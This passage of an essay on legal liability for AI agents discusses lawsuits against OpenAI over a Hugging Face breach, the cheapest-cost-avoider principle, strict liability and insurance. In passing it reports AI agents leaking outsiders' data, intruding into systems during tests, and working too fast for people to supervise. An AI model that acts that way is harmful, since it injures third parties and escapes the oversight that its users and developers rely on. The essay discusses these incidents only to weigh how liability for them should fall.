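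LASST was not the victim of the hack, and Hugging Face has not joined the suit. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* explains that LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent responding to the incident. This argument has some legal support, because California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes sue over unfair competition if it has diverted resources to protect its existing mission. However, under the unfair competition law, courts can issue orders and require the return of money but cannot award damages. If LASST won, outsiders might be safer in future, but nobody would be compensated for the incident.

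Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, mainly over harm from ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of deceptive trade practices and creating a public nuisance. In the one passage that bears on agents, the state quotes OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT agent, which promised that users could "effortlessly plan and book travel itineraries", to show that the company promoted ChatGPT for almost any task. Florida alleges that OpenAI's advertisements don't disclose that the product makes mistakes. If a court agreed, a developer would risk liability by advertising an agent as effortless while disclosing its doubts only in the system card.

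On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). The state cited the intrusions at Hugging Face and an Australian government health system, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*. The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), openly sympathetic to the state, adds that footnotes about mistakes would not be enough to let OpenAI advertise ChatGPT as safe. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* still described the injunction as a request.

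California's case against OpenAI is newer and more directly about agents. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's claims that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 known incidents. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

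California and LASST are suing over internal tests, and Florida is suing mostly over a chatbot. So none of them has asked a court to decide what a developer owes when a public preview leaks an outsider's email. The California case could still matter to Ben if the court explains how much a developer must do about a risk its own tests revealed.

### Who should pay

Many economists and lawyers would put liability on whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost, an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in 1970. Ana could have kept the agent out of her private letters, but the developer could have added one check that protected every user's correspondents. If that check would cost less than having a million people sort their mail, the developer should bear most of the loss.

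The legal scholar Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives reasons to doubt that users can control their agents well enough to bear liability for the harm they cause. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said which methods are acceptable and may not be able to follow what the agent does. People who delegate work usually protect themselves with incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt thinks these may fail with software that makes uninterpretable decisions at enormous speed and scale. He calls for new legal and technical infrastructure, with liability as one of its three principles. Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, made a similar point about companies at a Senate hearing, warning that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail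 (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

The ability to pay also matters. If Ana has only $3,000, a $9,000 judgment deters her no more than a $3,000 one, and Ben loses the other $6,000. These considerations favour making the developer liable by default and Ana liable for her own recklessness, for instance if she had told the agent to send buyers whatever they asked for. Excusing users altogether would give them less reason to read what they approve.

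Strict liability makes the developer pay for harm from a defect even if it took every reasonable precaution. Ben would not need to know what the engineers had tested or what another screen would have cost. Under negligence law, a careful developer pays nothing for unavoidable failures, however many users it has. Strict liability makes it pay for each one, so it has to consider whether releasing the agent to another million users is worth the extra harm. Nguyen and colleagues quote the classic defence by Justice Roger Traynor, who argued in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. However, a developer would also pay for faults that nobody could have found, and more care would not reduce that part of the bill.

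None of these rules helps victims much if the developer goes bankrupt, which is a reason to require start-ups to carry insurance. If one task in 100,000 causes a leak costing $10,000, a user who sets ten tasks a week creates an expected loss of $52 a year. An insurer would charge more than that to cover its own costs. It would also have a reason to demand safeguards and to charge careless developers extra.

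Insurance for agents would be hard to price because insurers rely on past losses, and nobody has a reliable count of the harm that agents do to outsiders. Many claims could also arrive together, since one bad update could make every copy of an agent leak data at once, whereas car accidents are mostly independent of each other. A government could begin by requiring modest cover that rises with the number of users, and by requiring developers to share their incident rates with insurers.

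### Would liability end useful previews?

Critics fear that rules like these would stop companies from releasing new products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that two of Hawley's bills, including the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy. Hawley's office says the act would hold companies accountable without stifling innovation. Nguyen and colleagues, who favour broader liability, concede that it may slow small developers, but they think the stronger incentive to prevent harm is worth it.

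The invented figures suggest that developers could accept liability and still run small previews. If one task in every 100,000 caused a $10,000 leak, a developer would owe about $30,000, or $30 per user, for a 30-week pilot in which 1,000 people each set ten tasks a week. With 2.8 million such users, it would owe about $2.8 million after the first week. A developer liable for every leak would therefore have good reason to learn what it could from the small group first.

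However, a start-up can't take much comfort from averages when it could face one enormous verdict. Its legal fees might exceed any damages, and it could owe them even in cases it won. Large companies can absorb such costs more easily, so heavy liability could leave the market to them. Outsiders would gain little if the remaining companies had better lawyers but no safer agents.

The critics could add that a preview also benefits people who pay nothing for it. When Anthropic publishes an attack rate or a safeguard, its competitors and their users can learn from it. A developer that is liable for all the harm from its previews but receives only part of the benefit may run too few of them. This is a fair objection to imposing full liability with nothing in return, but the law could reward useful previews without reducing Ben's compensation. For example, it could protect developers from punitive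 damages if they started with a small group, carried insurance and published their failures, while still requiring them to compensate everyone their agents had harmed.
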